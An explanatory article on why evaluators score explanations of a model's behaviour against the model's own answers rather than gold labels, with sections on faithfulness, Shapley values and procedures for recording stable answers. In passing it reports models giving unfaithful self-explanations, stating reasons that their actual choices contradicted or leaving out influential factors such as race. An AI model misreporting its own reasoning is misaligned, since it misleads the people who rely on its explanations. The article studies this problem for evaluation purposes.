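# Using a language model's own answers as ground truth when evaluating explanations of its behaviour

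## Model answers, outside labels and explanations

A language model is a computer program that takes text as input and produces text in reply. Its developers train a network of billions of adjustable numbers on a vast collection of writing, rather than writing rules for turning questions into answers. A person who inspects the trained numbers can learn almost nothing about why the model answered yes to one question and no to another. Researchers in explainable AI try to fill this gap with methods that produce explanations, which are descriptions people can follow of what led a model to a particular answer.

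Explanations can be wrong, so researchers test them against a standard. Evaluators usually use the model's own answer as that standard, whether or not it was correct, even though the correct answer seems like the natural choice. To understand why, a reader has to distinguish several things that the phrase "a good explanation" tends to blur.

### One patient

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, examined how well 18 language models explain their own answers. For part of their material, they built short patient descriptions from a heart-disease dataset published in 1989. One describes a man between 40 and 50 with non-anginal chest pain (pain that does not fit the usual pattern of a heart short of blood). His blood pressure, cholesterol, blood sugar and resting ECG are all normal. Exercise does not bring on angina, and the ST segment, part of the ECG trace,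 is flat. The model is asked whether he has heart disease.

The rest of the example is hypothetical. The model answers no, but the patient does have heart disease. When a doctor asks why it answered no, the model writes that the man is in his forties, an age at which the disease is uncommon.

The input in this example is the description together with the question. The model's answer is "no". When an evaluator records this first answer and then judges explanations against it, it serves as the reference answer, and the model that gave it is the explained model. The outside label, which researchers also call the gold label, is "yes". It comes from a dataset, an expert or the world, never from the model. The explanation is the sentence about the man's age. It is a self-explanation because the explained model wrote it. Other explanations come from separate programs that analyse the model.

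Some questions have no outside label. Mayne and colleagues also used Moral Machines, a collection of dilemmas about whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should kill, but left it out of their accuracy figures because the dilemmas have no objectively right answers. They could still check the model's explanations against its choices. In one case, GPT-5.2 let the car continue and kill four men, and explained the choice by a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes of the victims, the model chose to swerve into the men, so the principle it had stated did not describe its choices.

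### Wrong answers with faithful explanations

Accuracy is the share of a model's answers that match the outside labels. On the heart-disease questions, Mayne and colleagues measured 56.7% for GPT-5.2, 59.3% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 60.5% for Gemini 3 Pro, all at medium reasoning effort. Random guessing would average 50%. A wrong "no" like the one in the example was therefore not unusual for these models, which newer ones have since replaced.

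*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines the faithfulness of an explanation as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. Oana-Maria Camburu's definition, reproduced in *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023), adds that faithfulness is different from giving the correct argument for solving the task. Whatever the man's diagnosis, the sentence about his age is faithful if his age produced the model's "no", and unfaithful if the type of chest pain produced it and the model would have answered the same for a man of 65.

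| | Explanation is faithful | Explanation is unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer is wrong** (the patient has heart disease) | Age produced the "no", and the explanation gives age as the reason. It is a true account of a bad inference. | The type of chest pain produced the "no", but the explanation gives age as the reason. |
| **Answer is right** (the patient is healthy) | Age produced the "no", and the explanation gives age as the reason. The inference happened to come out right. | The type of chest pain produced the "no", but the explanation gives age as the reason. The correct answer makes the false account easy to believe. |

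The two rows differ only in the diagnosis. Two men, one ill and one healthy, could both fit the description exactly. The model would receive identical text for both, so its computation could not depend on which man was being described. (Some models add random variation to their answers, but that variation doesn't depend on the diagnosis either.) Changing the diagnosis therefore changes a case's row in the table but not its column.

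Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, make the same point about self-explanations in general. They say that a model may faithfully explain a wrong answer, and that a convincing explanation may misreport what influenced the answer. They worry more about convincing but unfaithful explanations, and cite studies in which people found self-explanations persuasive even when the answers were wrong.

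Some measurements also support the table. In *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026) studied models that write out their reasoning before answering, using mathematics problems and questions that require combining several facts. They estimated how much each model relied on earlier steps in ways that its written reasoning did not account for. Unfaithfulness in this sense was only weakly or inconsistently associated with whether the answer was correct, though it was associated with greater uncertainty in the model's final answer. The study applied one measure to one kind of explanation, so it does not prove that correctness and faithfulness are unrelated everywhere, but it does make a correct answer a poor reason to trust the reasoning that precedes it.

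### Explanations that match human reasons

People tend to judge an explanation by whether they would have given it themselves. Human alignment measures how closely an explanation matches the reasons people give for the outside label. If cardiologists marked the flat ST segment as the evidence for disease in this patient, an explanation that cites his age would score zero for human alignment, even if the model based its answer on his age.

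*Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale* (Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues, 2024) measured alignment and faithfulness on the same datasets. One example pairs the sentence "Five children playing soccer chase after a ball" with the statement that ten children are playing. The outside label is "contradiction", and the human annotators marked "five" and "ten" as the reason. Llama-3-8B, a small open model of the time, picked "children" and "playing", while GPT-4 Turbo picked "children" and "ten". The paper scored alignment by comparing each model's words with the annotators' words, counting both those the model wrongly included and those it missed.

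The procedure Fayyaz and colleagues used shows how human alignment differs from faithfulness. For human alignment, they asked each model for the words that supported the true label, because that is the label the human annotations justify. For faithfulness, they asked for the words that supported the label the model had predicted. So whenever a model misclassified an example, the two measurements used explanations of different answers.

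Plausibility means how convincing an explanation seems to people. One common way to measure it is agreement with human-marked evidence. The benchmark paper *ERASER* (2019), which assembled datasets with such markings, cautioned that this agreement does not establish whether a model relied on the marked words. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst thing the judge could receive.

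Human alignment and faithfulness can rise together, but alignment can also rise while faithfulness falls. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten open models from the older Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 families to edit texts so that the models' own answers would change. Larger models succeeded more often, and their edits also fell more often on the words that human annotators had marked. But when the researchers told the models to identify the key evidence before editing it, the edits moved closer to the human markings and changed the models' answers less often, which an evaluator looking only at human alignment would have recorded as an improvement.

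An explanation's factual accuracy is easy to mistake for faithfulness. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (Madsen, Chandar and Reddy, 2024) distinguishes explanations that are true to the world from explanations that are true to the model. The model's statement that heart disease is less common among men in their forties than among older men is true, but it may not be why the model answered "no".

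### Kinds of explanation

The form of an explanation determines which tests researchers can run on it. A counterfactual explanation is an edited input that is supposed to change the model's answer. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that rates a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135 at high risk of heart disease. Its explanation is that it would have predicted low risk if his systolic pressure had been 110. For the man in his forties, a counterfactual explanation might be the same description with the age changed to over 60.

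A list of important words, also called a feature attribution or highlight, shows which parts of the input mattered most, here perhaps only "between 40 and 50 years old". The model being explained can write the list itself, or a separate method can compute it, for instance by deleting each word in turn and measuring how much the model's output changes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes the usual result as one importance score for every word or word fragment in the input.

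In a redaction, the model returns the whole input with the important words blanked out, so that nobody could work out the answer from what remains. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes this task from listing the important words, because the model has to erase them in place and preserve the rest of the sentence.

The remaining two kinds of explanation are ordinary prose. Step-by-step reasoning, or chain of thought, comes before the answer, and a free-text reason comes after it. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, obtained free-text reasons by asking a model to justify its existing answer without changing it.

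Sun writes the two orders as probabilities. Let *x* be the input, *y* the answer, *z* a free-text reason and *r* a chain of reasoning:

- Reason after the answer: the model draws *y* from p(*y* | *x*), then *z* from p(*z* | *x*, *y*).
- Reasoning before the answer: the model draws *r* from p(*r* | *x*), then *y* from p(*y* | *x*, *r*).

An explanation written after the answer cannot have caused that answer and can at best describe what did. Reasoning written before the answer is part of what the model works from, so it may have shaped the answer. But as Sun notes, a coherent chain of steps can still be a justification for an answer that other factors determined.

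### Two meanings of "ground truth"

In most sciences, "ground truth" means the facts researchers use to check an instrument or a theory. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) distinguishes two meanings of the phrase in research on explanations. The first refers to the process behind the data and identifies the features responsible for the outside label. The second refers to the model and identifies the features that influence its answer, including any spurious ones it should have ignored. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues adopt the second meaning, which they describe as the focus of most evaluation frameworks, and build artificial datasets to suit it.

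For the patient, the meanings give different answers. The feature associated with heart disease may be his flat ST segment, but by assumption the model answered "no" because of his age. An explanation that gave the ST segment as the reason would be medically correct but false as an account of the model.

Usage is looser in practice, because machine-learning researchers also call the outside labels the ground truth. Mayne and colleagues use the term both ways in their 2026 paper, reporting accuracy against "ground truth" labels and also noting that ground truth explanations are "not practically observable".

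### Observed answers and unobserved reasons

A model's answer can serve as ground truth only for the fact that the model gave that answer on that occasion. An evaluator can observe this directly by submitting the description and recording the answer, such as "no". Hong and Roth used answers this way when they asked people to predict the answers of a "robot", which was actually a language model. They told participants to predict what the robot would answer and set aside their own view of the correct answer, so a prediction that matched the robot's mistake counted as a success.

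Nobody can write down the model's reasons in the same way. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that human judges cannot supply them, because people who already understood the model would not need an explanation. Researchers can inspect the network's internal activity, but Sun cautions that a match between an explanation and selected internal signals may capture only part of the computation. Asking the model does not solve the problem either, because its reply is another output that needs explaining. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that language models have no access to the processes that generate their outputs, but this may be too strong. In 2026 experiments by Mayne and colleagues, a model's self-explanations helped an observer predict its other answers slightly but consistently better than explanations from a different model that had given the same answer, so self-explanations seem to contain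 some information about the model's own workings.

Evaluators have to infer a model's reasons from its answers. The simplest way is to compare its answers for two patients who differ only in age. If the model answers no for the younger patient and yes for the older one, age affected the answer, and an explanation that doesn't mention age is incomplete.

Mayne and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 whether a woman in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000 a year. She was White, had never married, and worked full-time as an executive manager. The model answered yes and gave her occupation as the dominant factor. It answered no for a Black, divorced woman with the same job, although its explanation of the first answer had mentioned neither race nor marital status. It is reasonable to infer from the two recorded answers that the explanation omitted something influential, but each model answered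 each profile only once, and chance variation accounts for some reversals. The answers also do not show whether the omitted factor was race, marital status or the combination, because both features changed at once.

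## Why evaluators use the model's own answer as the reference

When the doctor asks why the model answered "no" about the man in his forties, any explanation has to account for that "no". An evaluator who scored explanations against the outside label would favour one that gave good grounds for "yes", such as the flat ST segment, even though the model never gave that answer.

Wrong answers need explaining at least as much as right ones. If a hospital finds that its model misses heart disease in younger men, the staff will want to know which parts of the descriptions lead to the mistake. If a test can identify good explanations only for correct answers, the staff can't use it to decide which explanation method to trust.

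### The argument against gold labels

In 2020, Jacovi and Goldberg gave five guidelines for testing faithfulness, one of which is that the test should not involve human-provided gold labels. They argue that researchers should be able to interpret incorrect predictions "just the same as correct ones", and that relying on gold labels introduces people's prior beliefs about what the model should do, which pushes the evaluation towards measuring plausibility.

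A gold label gives an answer without reasons, but scoring explanations against it still rewards those that make the correct answer look justified, which are the ones a knowledgeable person would give. For example, a method that always reported the finding a cardiologist would cite for the true diagnosis would score well against the gold labels, even though its output would be the same if the model guessed at random.

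*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes a finding by Julius Adebayo and colleagues about guided backpropagation, a method that highlights the parts of an image behind a classification. When the researchers replaced an image classifier's trained numbers with random ones, the highlights looked much the same. Such highlights can't reveal much about what a particular classifier learned, though they may look sensible to a person.

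Jacovi and Goldberg's paper is an opinion piece, and the rule rests on their definition of faithfulness rather than on an experiment. Someone who wants to know whether a model relies on medically sound evidence has no reason to follow the rule, because they aren't measuring faithfulness. The rule also applies only to how evaluators score explanations, so they can still use labels to choose test inputs. In 2026, Mayne and colleagues made sure the cases used to test each explanation had a mix of outside labels, then scored predictions about those cases against the model's answers.

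In *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025) applied the rule to language models and criticised two earlier studies for putting the gold label in the prompt without finding out what the model would have decided by itself. One of their examples shows how much the possible standards can differ. They gave Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from 2024, a school mathematics problem about a care package. Ken puts 2 pounds of jelly beans in a box, adds enough brownies to triple the weight, adds 2 more pounds of jelly beans, and then doubles the weight with gummy worms. The model correctly answered 16.

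The researchers then told the model to rewrite the problem so that its answer would be 25. The model changed the first 2 pounds to 3. The correct answer to the new problem is 22, but the model answered 26 when the researchers gave it the new problem.

The rewritten problem is a counterfactual explanation, and it amounts to a prediction that the model will answer 25. Only the 26 can test that prediction, and the explanation fails. If the model had made a different arithmetic mistake and answered 25, the explanation would have passed, although 25 is wrong. If the model had correctly answered 22, the explanation would still have failed. (Starting with 3.5 pounds would have made 25 the correct answer.)

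### The tiger shark and the hammerhead

Scoring against the true label also mixes the model's accuracy into the explanation method's score. Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, describes this problem for class activation mapping, a family of methods that produce a heatmap of the image regions behind a classifier's score for one class. The evaluator has to choose that class, and earlier studies often chose the true label or kept only the images that the classifier got right.

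In Cai's example, the image classifier ResNet-18 labels a tiger shark as a hammerhead. The heatmap for "hammerhead" highlights the shark's tail rather than its whole body. Cai suggests that a user might infer that the tail's resemblance to a hammerhead caused the error. This is a guess, because a heatmap shows where the evidence was but not how the classifier used it. However, the guess is about the error the classifier made, whereas a heatmap for "tiger shark" would have shown the evidence for a class it had ranked lower.

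The effect on scores is easiest to see in one of Cai's measures, average drop. Let *y* be the classifier's confidence in the chosen class on the full image, and *o* its confidence when it receives only the highlighted regions. The drop for one image is max(0, *y* − *o*) / *y*, and a lower average is better. Suppose the classifier gives "hammerhead" a confidence of 0.80 and "tiger shark" 0.04. A fall of 0.03 in confidence is a drop of under 4% for "hammerhead" but 75% for "tiger shark". The explanation method would score badly for the tiger shark largely because the classifier had so little confidence in that class on the full image.

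A model's answer often differs from the true label. ResNet-18 classified 69.76% of Cai's 50,000 test images correctly, so scoring explanations by the true label would have meant using a class the model did not choose for about 15,000 images. For the most accurate classifier in the study, at 85.83%, this would have happened for about 7,000 images. An explanation method's average score could therefore differ between two classifiers just because one made more mistakes. Cai used the predicted label for this reason, and also because users often have only the prediction.

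Cai accepts that the true label is a reasonable choice when a classifier is consistently accurate. If a model is right 99% of the time, the two standards agree on 99% of inputs and the averages will barely differ. The remaining 1% may still be the cases that made someone ask for an explanation. (Discarding them, as some studies do, removes the confusion but leaves the errors unexplained.)

### Inputs without a correct answer

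Some questions, such as the self-driving-car dilemmas or which of two poems is better, have no external label to score against. A model can still answer them, and people may want to know why it gave the answer it did.

Leaving out questions that have no correct answer could hide a weakness in a model's explanations. Mayne and colleagues measured how much a model's explanation of one answer improved an observer's predictions of its answers to similar cases, as a share of the largest improvement possible. Averaged over 18 models, the improvement was 42.8% for questions about diabetes but only 6.0% for dilemmas about self-driving cars, the lowest of their seven datasets. An evaluation that required correct answers would have excluded those dilemmas.

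Edited inputs raise the same difficulty. To check whether age produced the "no", an evaluator might change the man's age to 65 and submit the description again. The 65-year-old is invented, so no doctor has examined him. The evaluator can't reuse the original label, because the edit may have changed the right answer. Mathematics problems are an exception, because anyone can work out the answer to the new version, as with Ken's box. For most other edits, the model's answer is the only one available, and getting it takes a single run of the model.

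### Surrogate models and fidelity

The practice is older than language models. In the 1990s, Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik built TREPAN, a program that turns a trained neural network into a decision tree, a branching series of simple tests that a person can read. TREPAN passes examples to the network and fits the tree to the network's classifications, whether or not they are correct. A simple model built to copy a complex one is called a surrogate. LIME, a method from 2016, builds a surrogate for the complex model's behaviour around a single input. It creates variations on the input, collects the complex model's outputs and fits a simple model to them.

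Researchers judge a surrogate by its fidelity, which Jacovi and Goldberg describe as the degree to which it can mimic the original model's decisions. If *f* is the original model, *g* the surrogate and *y* the outside label, then:

- Fidelity is the share of inputs on which *g*(*x*) = *f*(*x*).
- The surrogate's accuracy is the share of inputs on which *g*(*x*) = *y*.

Fidelity and accuracy can differ widely. Mayne and colleagues measured GPT-5.2's accuracy on the heart-disease questions at 56.7%, so a perfect copy of GPT-5.2 would have 100% fidelity but only 56.7% accuracy. A program that diagnosed every patient correctly would match GPT-5.2's answers only 56.7% of the time, a little better than a coin flip.

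Mayne and colleagues extend the idea to prose. They treat a language model's self-explanation as a kind of surrogate, because a reader can use it to predict the model's answers in similar cases. Fidelity has the same limit for prose as for trees, because two systems can give matching answers for different reasons.

### Explanations that are true to the data

The most serious alternative to judging explanations by the model alone is to judge them by whether they reflect the relationships in the data, even those the model ignores. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue for this when the user wants to learn about the data rather than the model. For example, a biologist may train a model on gene measurements to learn about a disease, and would happily replace it with any other that predicted equally well.

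Their case concerns Shapley values, a way of dividing credit for a model's output among its input features. Lloyd Shapley devised the method in 1953 to share out the winnings of a cooperative game. Applied to a model, it reveals the features one at a time, records how much the expected output changes as each becomes known, and averages the changes over every possible order. The difficulty is that most models need a complete input, so the analyst must decide what to assume about features that are still hidden. Write v(S) for the expected output when only the features in the set S are known. There are two main definitions:

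- **Interventional:** v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)]. The "do" means that the analyst sets the known features by hand. The hidden ones take values from the whole population, regardless of the known ones.
- **Observational:** v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]. The hidden features take values from people who share the known ones. Many papers call this the conditional definition.

A hypothetical health score uses waist circumference and ignores body mass index (BMI). Both features are standardized to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and they follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.8. The score is 10 times the standardized waist measurement, so a person one standard deviation above average on both features scores 10, compared with a population average of 0.

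| Features known | Expected score, interventional | Expected score, observational |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Waist only | 10 | 10 |
| BMI only | 0 | 8 |
| Both | 10 | 10 |

The definitions give different results only when BMI is known and waist is hidden. Under the interventional definition, waist still takes values from the whole population, so its average stays at 0. Under the observational definition, a person with this BMI probably has a large waist too, on average 0.8 standard deviations above the mean, which gives an expected score of 8.

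Waist and BMI can be added in either order. With the interventional method, waist adds 10 in both orders and BMI adds nothing, so waist gets a credit of 10 and BMI gets 0. With the observational method, waist adds 10 if it comes first but only 2 (from 8 to 10) if it comes second, so its credit is the average, 6. BMI adds 8 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its credit is 4.

For any correlation ρ, and for a score of β times the waist measurement *w*, with BMI written as *b*, the observational credits are:

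- Waist: β*w* − ½βρ*b*
- BMI: ½βρ*b*

BMI gets no credit when there is no correlation, and the definitions agree. With perfect correlation, this person's credit is split in half, even though the formula for the score hasn't changed.

The interventional credits measure how much the score depends on each feature. If a clerk mistyped the BMI, the score would stay the same, so BMI gets no credit. The observational credits measure how informative each feature is about the score. Someone who knew only this person's BMI could guess the score well, so BMI gets a substantial share.

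Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in real data. They trained a linear model on health-survey records of 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. BMI was not an input. When the researchers included BMI among the features to be credited, it received no interventional credit, but it did receive observational credit, and the other features' shares shrank. The explanation changed because the analysts had listed another column, which is awkward for an explanation meant to describe the model. However, Chen and colleagues point out that this sensitivity could expose a model that indirectly depends on a characteristic its developers had deliberately excluded, such as race. They add that an ordinary check of correlations could also reveal this.

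Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the interventional definition is the right one. They distinguish a person's real characteristics from the values someone enters into the program. Waist and BMI may be hard to separate in a body, but anyone can change one entry without changing the other. The analyst therefore needs to know only that the inputs cause the output, not how the features affect each other in the world. In their experiments, the interventional values also had smaller errors, but this adds little to the argument because they measured error against a formula for linear models that is itself the interventional answer.

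The main objection to the interventional definition is that it can test a model on impossible cases, such as a very large waist combined with a very low BMI. This is harmless in the example because the score ignores BMI. But a more complicated model might behave strangely on such inputs, and the explanation would then reflect behaviour that no real case would produce. Gnasso (2026), in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, considers this a real drawback when the question is which features carry information about the prediction, but treats the two definitions as measuring different quantities and calls neither wrong.

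Practice remains divided. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the observational definition as standard, but Gnasso notes that recent releases of TreeSHAP, a widely used program, default to the interventional one.

### The loan applicant and the biologist

Chen and colleagues used two applications to show that the right definition depends on the purpose. In the first, a lender turns down an applicant who wants to know what to change. They trained a model on data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site, to predict default. They then ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and set up to ten of them, one after another, to the population average. Predicted risk fell much further when they followed the interventional ranking, because the observational ranking credited features that had little or no effect on the prediction.

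This result follows almost directly from the definitions. In a linear model, a feature's interventional credit is its coefficient times its distance from the average, which is how much the output moves when someone sets that feature to the average. The test establishes which definition suits a rejected applicant, but it doesn't show that the changes would make anyone more likely to repay, because the researchers measured the model's predictions, not actual defaults.

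The second application used measurements of 1,000 genes from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. To know in advance which genes mattered, the researchers picked 40 at random and created an artificial drug response by summing their activity and adding noise. They then trained a Lasso model, a linear model that tends to pick a few features from each correlated group and ignore the rest. The model could therefore leave out a gene that mattered and use a correlated one instead. Observational credit restored some of these missing genes, and the observational ranking recovered more of the 40 than the interventional one.

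The researchers also got a similar result by training an Elastic Net, a linear model that spreads weight across correlated features. With this model, the interventional ranking recovered more of the true genes than it had with Lasso. Fitting the model took seconds, while the observational calculation took six hours on a laptop. A biologist can therefore keep explanations that are true to the model and choose a model that better reflects the data.

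Chen and colleagues also used a different standard of success for each application. They checked the loan explanations against the model's own predictions. They checked the gene explanations against an outside standard, the 40 genes that had generated the drug response, because the biologist's question was about the drug. They concluded that being true to the model is best for "most applications of explainable AI", where the aim is to explain the model itself.

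The observational definition does not use the outside label either. In the waist example, both sets of credits add up to the model's score of 10, whether or not that score was a good guide to the person's health. The definitions differ in how they divide the model's output among the features. We assumed that the model answered "no" for the man in his forties because of his age. An observational method could still give part of the credit to his flat ST segment if the two features tended to occur together in the records. That might interest someone studying heart disease, but it would mislead the doctor who asked why the model answered "no".

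## Recording a stable reference answer

To judge an explanation of the model's "no", an evaluator needs a record of that "no" and a way to find out what the model answers when the description changes. Both come from running the model, so carelessness in how the evaluator runs it can make an explanation look better or worse than it is. For self-explanations that researchers test by changing the input, the procedure has five steps:

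1. Fix the wording of the question and the form of the answer.
2. Decide whether the model reasons in writing before it answers.
3. Ask the question and record the reply. This is the reference answer.
4. Ask for the explanation.
5. Give the model the changed input in a fresh session, with the wording from step 1, and compare its new answer with what the explanation implied.

A session is one conversation. The model works from all the text in it, and a new session starts without any of that text.

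### Asking the question

Mayne and colleagues (2025) put each patient's age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol into a template that listed the two permitted answers. The model had to reply in JSON, a data format that a program can read without interpreting prose. If a model replies more freely, the evaluator needs rules for extracting the answer, and those rules can fail. Madsen and colleagues used simple rules and checked every extraction by hand.

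The prompt's wording has to stay the same before and after the explanation. Some of the tests by Madsen and colleagues blank out words, so they warned the model about redactions in the prompt template and allowed the answer "unknown". They kept the warning even when no words were blanked out. Otherwise, a changed answer could have come from the new instructions rather than the missing words.

Whether the model explains itself before or after answering can also change its answer. In *The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024), Llama 2 70B, an open model from 2023, judged whether one sentence follows from another. It was right 85.5% of the time when it answered first, but only 74.9% when it wrote the explanation first, so the two orders must have produced different answers on at least a tenth of the examples. Either order is legitimate, but an evaluator who recorded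 answers in one order and re-tested in the other would mistake those differences for effects of the edits.

The evaluator should keep the full reply, the settings, the date and the exact model version along with the answer. Companies withdraw versions, sometimes in the middle of a study. In *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (2026), the researchers had to repeat some measurements for a physics test on a successor model because Google had retired the Gemini 3 Pro preview they started with. Re-testing an explanation on a successor would compare answers from two different models, so it is safer to re-test soon after recording the answer.

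Mayne and colleagues avoided a separate re-test by recording the model's answer for every possible patient. They allowed 11 ages, 2 sexes, 8 blood pressures and 11 cholesterol levels, which makes 1,936 patients. When the model proposed an edited patient, they looked up the model's recorded answer for that patient. This works only when the possible inputs are few enough to list. An edited film review needs a new run because there are too many possible reviews to list.

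### Refusals and "unknown"

An "unknown" can count for or against an explanation. If the explanation lists the words the model needed to answer, the model should be unable to answer once they are deleted, so "unknown" is a success. If the explanation is an edited patient description that is supposed to get a "yes", "unknown" is a failure. Inputs that get "unknown" before any words are deleted can't be used in a deletion test, because there is no answer for the deletion to remove.

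Madsen and colleagues discarded refusals, such as a reply that an AI model cannot do the task. This is reasonable when the model gives no first answer or no explanation, because there is nothing to test. But discarding refusals at the re-test can make the explanations look better than they are. Suppose that out of 100 edited inputs, 60 reach the intended answer, 20 leave the answer unchanged and 20 produce refusals. The success rate is 60% if refusals count as failures and 75% if the evaluator drops them. Readers need the number of refusals to judge either figure.

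Dehghanighobadi and colleagues reported how often each model produced a usable edited input. On questions about people's incomes, Gemma-2-9B did so 0.2% of the time, or in about one case in 500. Its validity on that task was 0%, but that figure means very little because it rests on a single case.

### Keeping the first exchange out of the re-test

Suppose the evaluator asks the model to edit the description of the man in his forties so that the model would answer "yes", and the model changes his age to 65. If the evaluator then asks about the 65-year-old in the same conversation, the model might answer "yes" because of the earlier request rather than the edited description. Madsen and colleagues required a new session for this reason, and *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) adapts their method and keeps the rule.

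Dehghanighobadi and colleagues measured how much this matters by running the last step both ways. The table gives validity (the share of edited inputs that produced the intended answer) for some of their models and tasks.

| Task | Model | Fresh session | First exchange visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | Mistral-Small-24B | 0% | 86% |
| School mathematics | Gemma-2-27B | 6% | 85% |
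| Predicting income | Llama-3.3-70B | 67% | 99% |
| Yes-or-no decisions about people | Llama-3.3-70B | 90% | 77% |
| Sentiment of film reviews | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 92% | 54% |

On mathematics, leaving the first exchange in view would have made an almost complete failure look like a success. The simplest explanation, which the experiment doesn't prove, is that the model copied the answer. The request named the intended answer, such as the 25 in the problem about Ken's box, so a model that could still see the request could repeat the number without solving the problem.

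An evaluator can't correct for the problem by subtracting a fixed amount, because the visible exchange lowered validity in the last two rows. The direction of the effect can change even for the same model on the same task. When the researchers told Mistral-Small to identify the important parts of a mathematics problem and alter only those, its validity was 74% in a fresh session and 1% with the exchange visible.

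Newer models also differ in how much a conversation changes their answers. *Who Flips?* (2026) presented seven models with arguments against their correct answers. The share of answers that changed differed by 80 percentage points between the most and least stable models. Re-testing a model with the conversation history in its context would partly measure this susceptibility rather than the quality of the explanation.

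The model does need to see its first answer at step 4, because the doctor wants to know why it answered "no". Otherwise, a model whose answers vary might justify a "yes". Seeing the "no" may make it easier for the model to produce a justification unrelated to how it reached that answer, but the re-test is meant to catch this. Mayne and colleagues asked the model for each edited patient in the same conversation as its original answer, then judged the edited patient by the model's answers in separate conversations.

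The detailed examples from Madsen and colleagues use separate sessions for the answer, the edit and the re-test. The edit request names the opposite sentiment but doesn't mention the model's own answer. This is also a fair test, though asking the model how to make a review positive, as in the default wording, is not quite the same as asking what would change its own answer.

### One answer, a majority or the probabilities

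Even with the same prompt in a fresh session, a model may not repeat itself. Language models write one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step the network computes a score *s* for every possible token, and the software converts the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(s_i / T) / Σ_j exp(s_j / T)

The software then draws a token at random according to these probabilities. Raising the temperature, *T*, makes the probabilities more even, and as *T* approaches zero, the top-scoring token's probability approaches 1 (unless there is an exact tie). At "temperature zero", the software skips the draw and always takes the top-scoring token, which is called greedy decoding.

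Suppose that at temperature 1 the model answers "no" for the man in his forties 60% of the time and "yes" 40%. A single recorded answer then has a 40% chance of being the less common one. Two runs on the same unedited description would disagree with probability 2 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 48%, so an edit with no influence would seem to change the answer almost half the time. For a patient who gets "no" 90% of the time, two runs would disagree 18% of the time. Evaluators can estimate this background rate by rerunning some inputs unedited.

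Greedy decoding removes the random draw and needs only one run. In this example it would give "no", but the evaluator would not learn whether the split was 60 to 40 or 99 to 1. If the model reasons before answering, greedy decoding follows only one chain of reasoning, which may not lead to the answer most chains reach.

Another method is to run the model several times and record the most common answer. If the model answers "no" 60% of the time, the majority of five runs will be "no" only 68% of the time, and the majority of 25 runs 85% of the time. If it answers "no" 90% of the time, the majority of five runs will be "no" 99% of the time. When the split is nearly even, marking the case as unstable may be more sensible than running the model dozens of times to settle it. The explanation should come from a run that gave the majority answer, because otherwise it will explain a different answer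 from the one recorded.

Siegel and colleagues argue for using the probabilities themselves. If an edit raises the probability of "yes" from 49% to 51%, the top answer changes and a test based on hard answers counts the edit as important. If another edit raises it from 1% to 49%, the top answer stays the same and the test counts the edit as irrelevant, although it had a far larger effect. They measured the size of a change by the total variation distance between the probabilities before (*P*) and after (*Q*):

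TVD(P, Q) = ½ Σ_x |P(x) − Q(x)|

With two possible answers, this is the change in the probability of either one, so the edits score 0.02 and 0.48. In one of their examples with three possible labels, the text describes a carriage pulled by four horses, and the model has to judge the claim that the horses are scrawny. Inserting "joyous" before "horses" produced a distance of 0.7.

Their experiments support the argument less directly than they may seem to. An older test checks whether an explanation mentions an inserted word that changed the answer. Llama 2 70B failed this test 24.1% of the time on common-sense questions and 29.3% of the time on the sentence pairs. The new measure is the correlation between how much a word mattered and whether the explanation mentioned it. By this measure, the model's explanations did better on the sentence pairs, with a correlation of 0.411 compared with 0.083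 on the common-sense questions. But unlike the older test, the new measure doesn't reward explanations that repeat most of the input, and the explanations for the common-sense questions often did that. This may explain more of the reversal than the use of probabilities does, though the example of the 49% and the 51% is convincing without the reversal.

Probabilities are easy to read when the model answers immediately and the provider reveals them. They are harder to get when the model reasons first. As before, *x* is the input, *r* the reasoning and *y* the answer:

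p(y | x) = Σ_r p(r | x) p(y | x, r)

The probability of "no" at the end of one chain is only p(*y* | *x*, *r*), which will often be close to 0 or 1 because the reasoning has already determined the answer. To estimate p(*y* | *x*), the evaluator has to sample many chains and count the answers. A majority vote needs the same runs, so the evaluator can record the counts along with the majority answer without extra sampling.

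A model's stated confidence does not reliably give the same information. According to Madsen and colleagues, Shiyuan Huang and others tried to use ChatGPT's stated confidence this way, but failed because the scores were poorly calibrated.

### Identical requests at temperature zero

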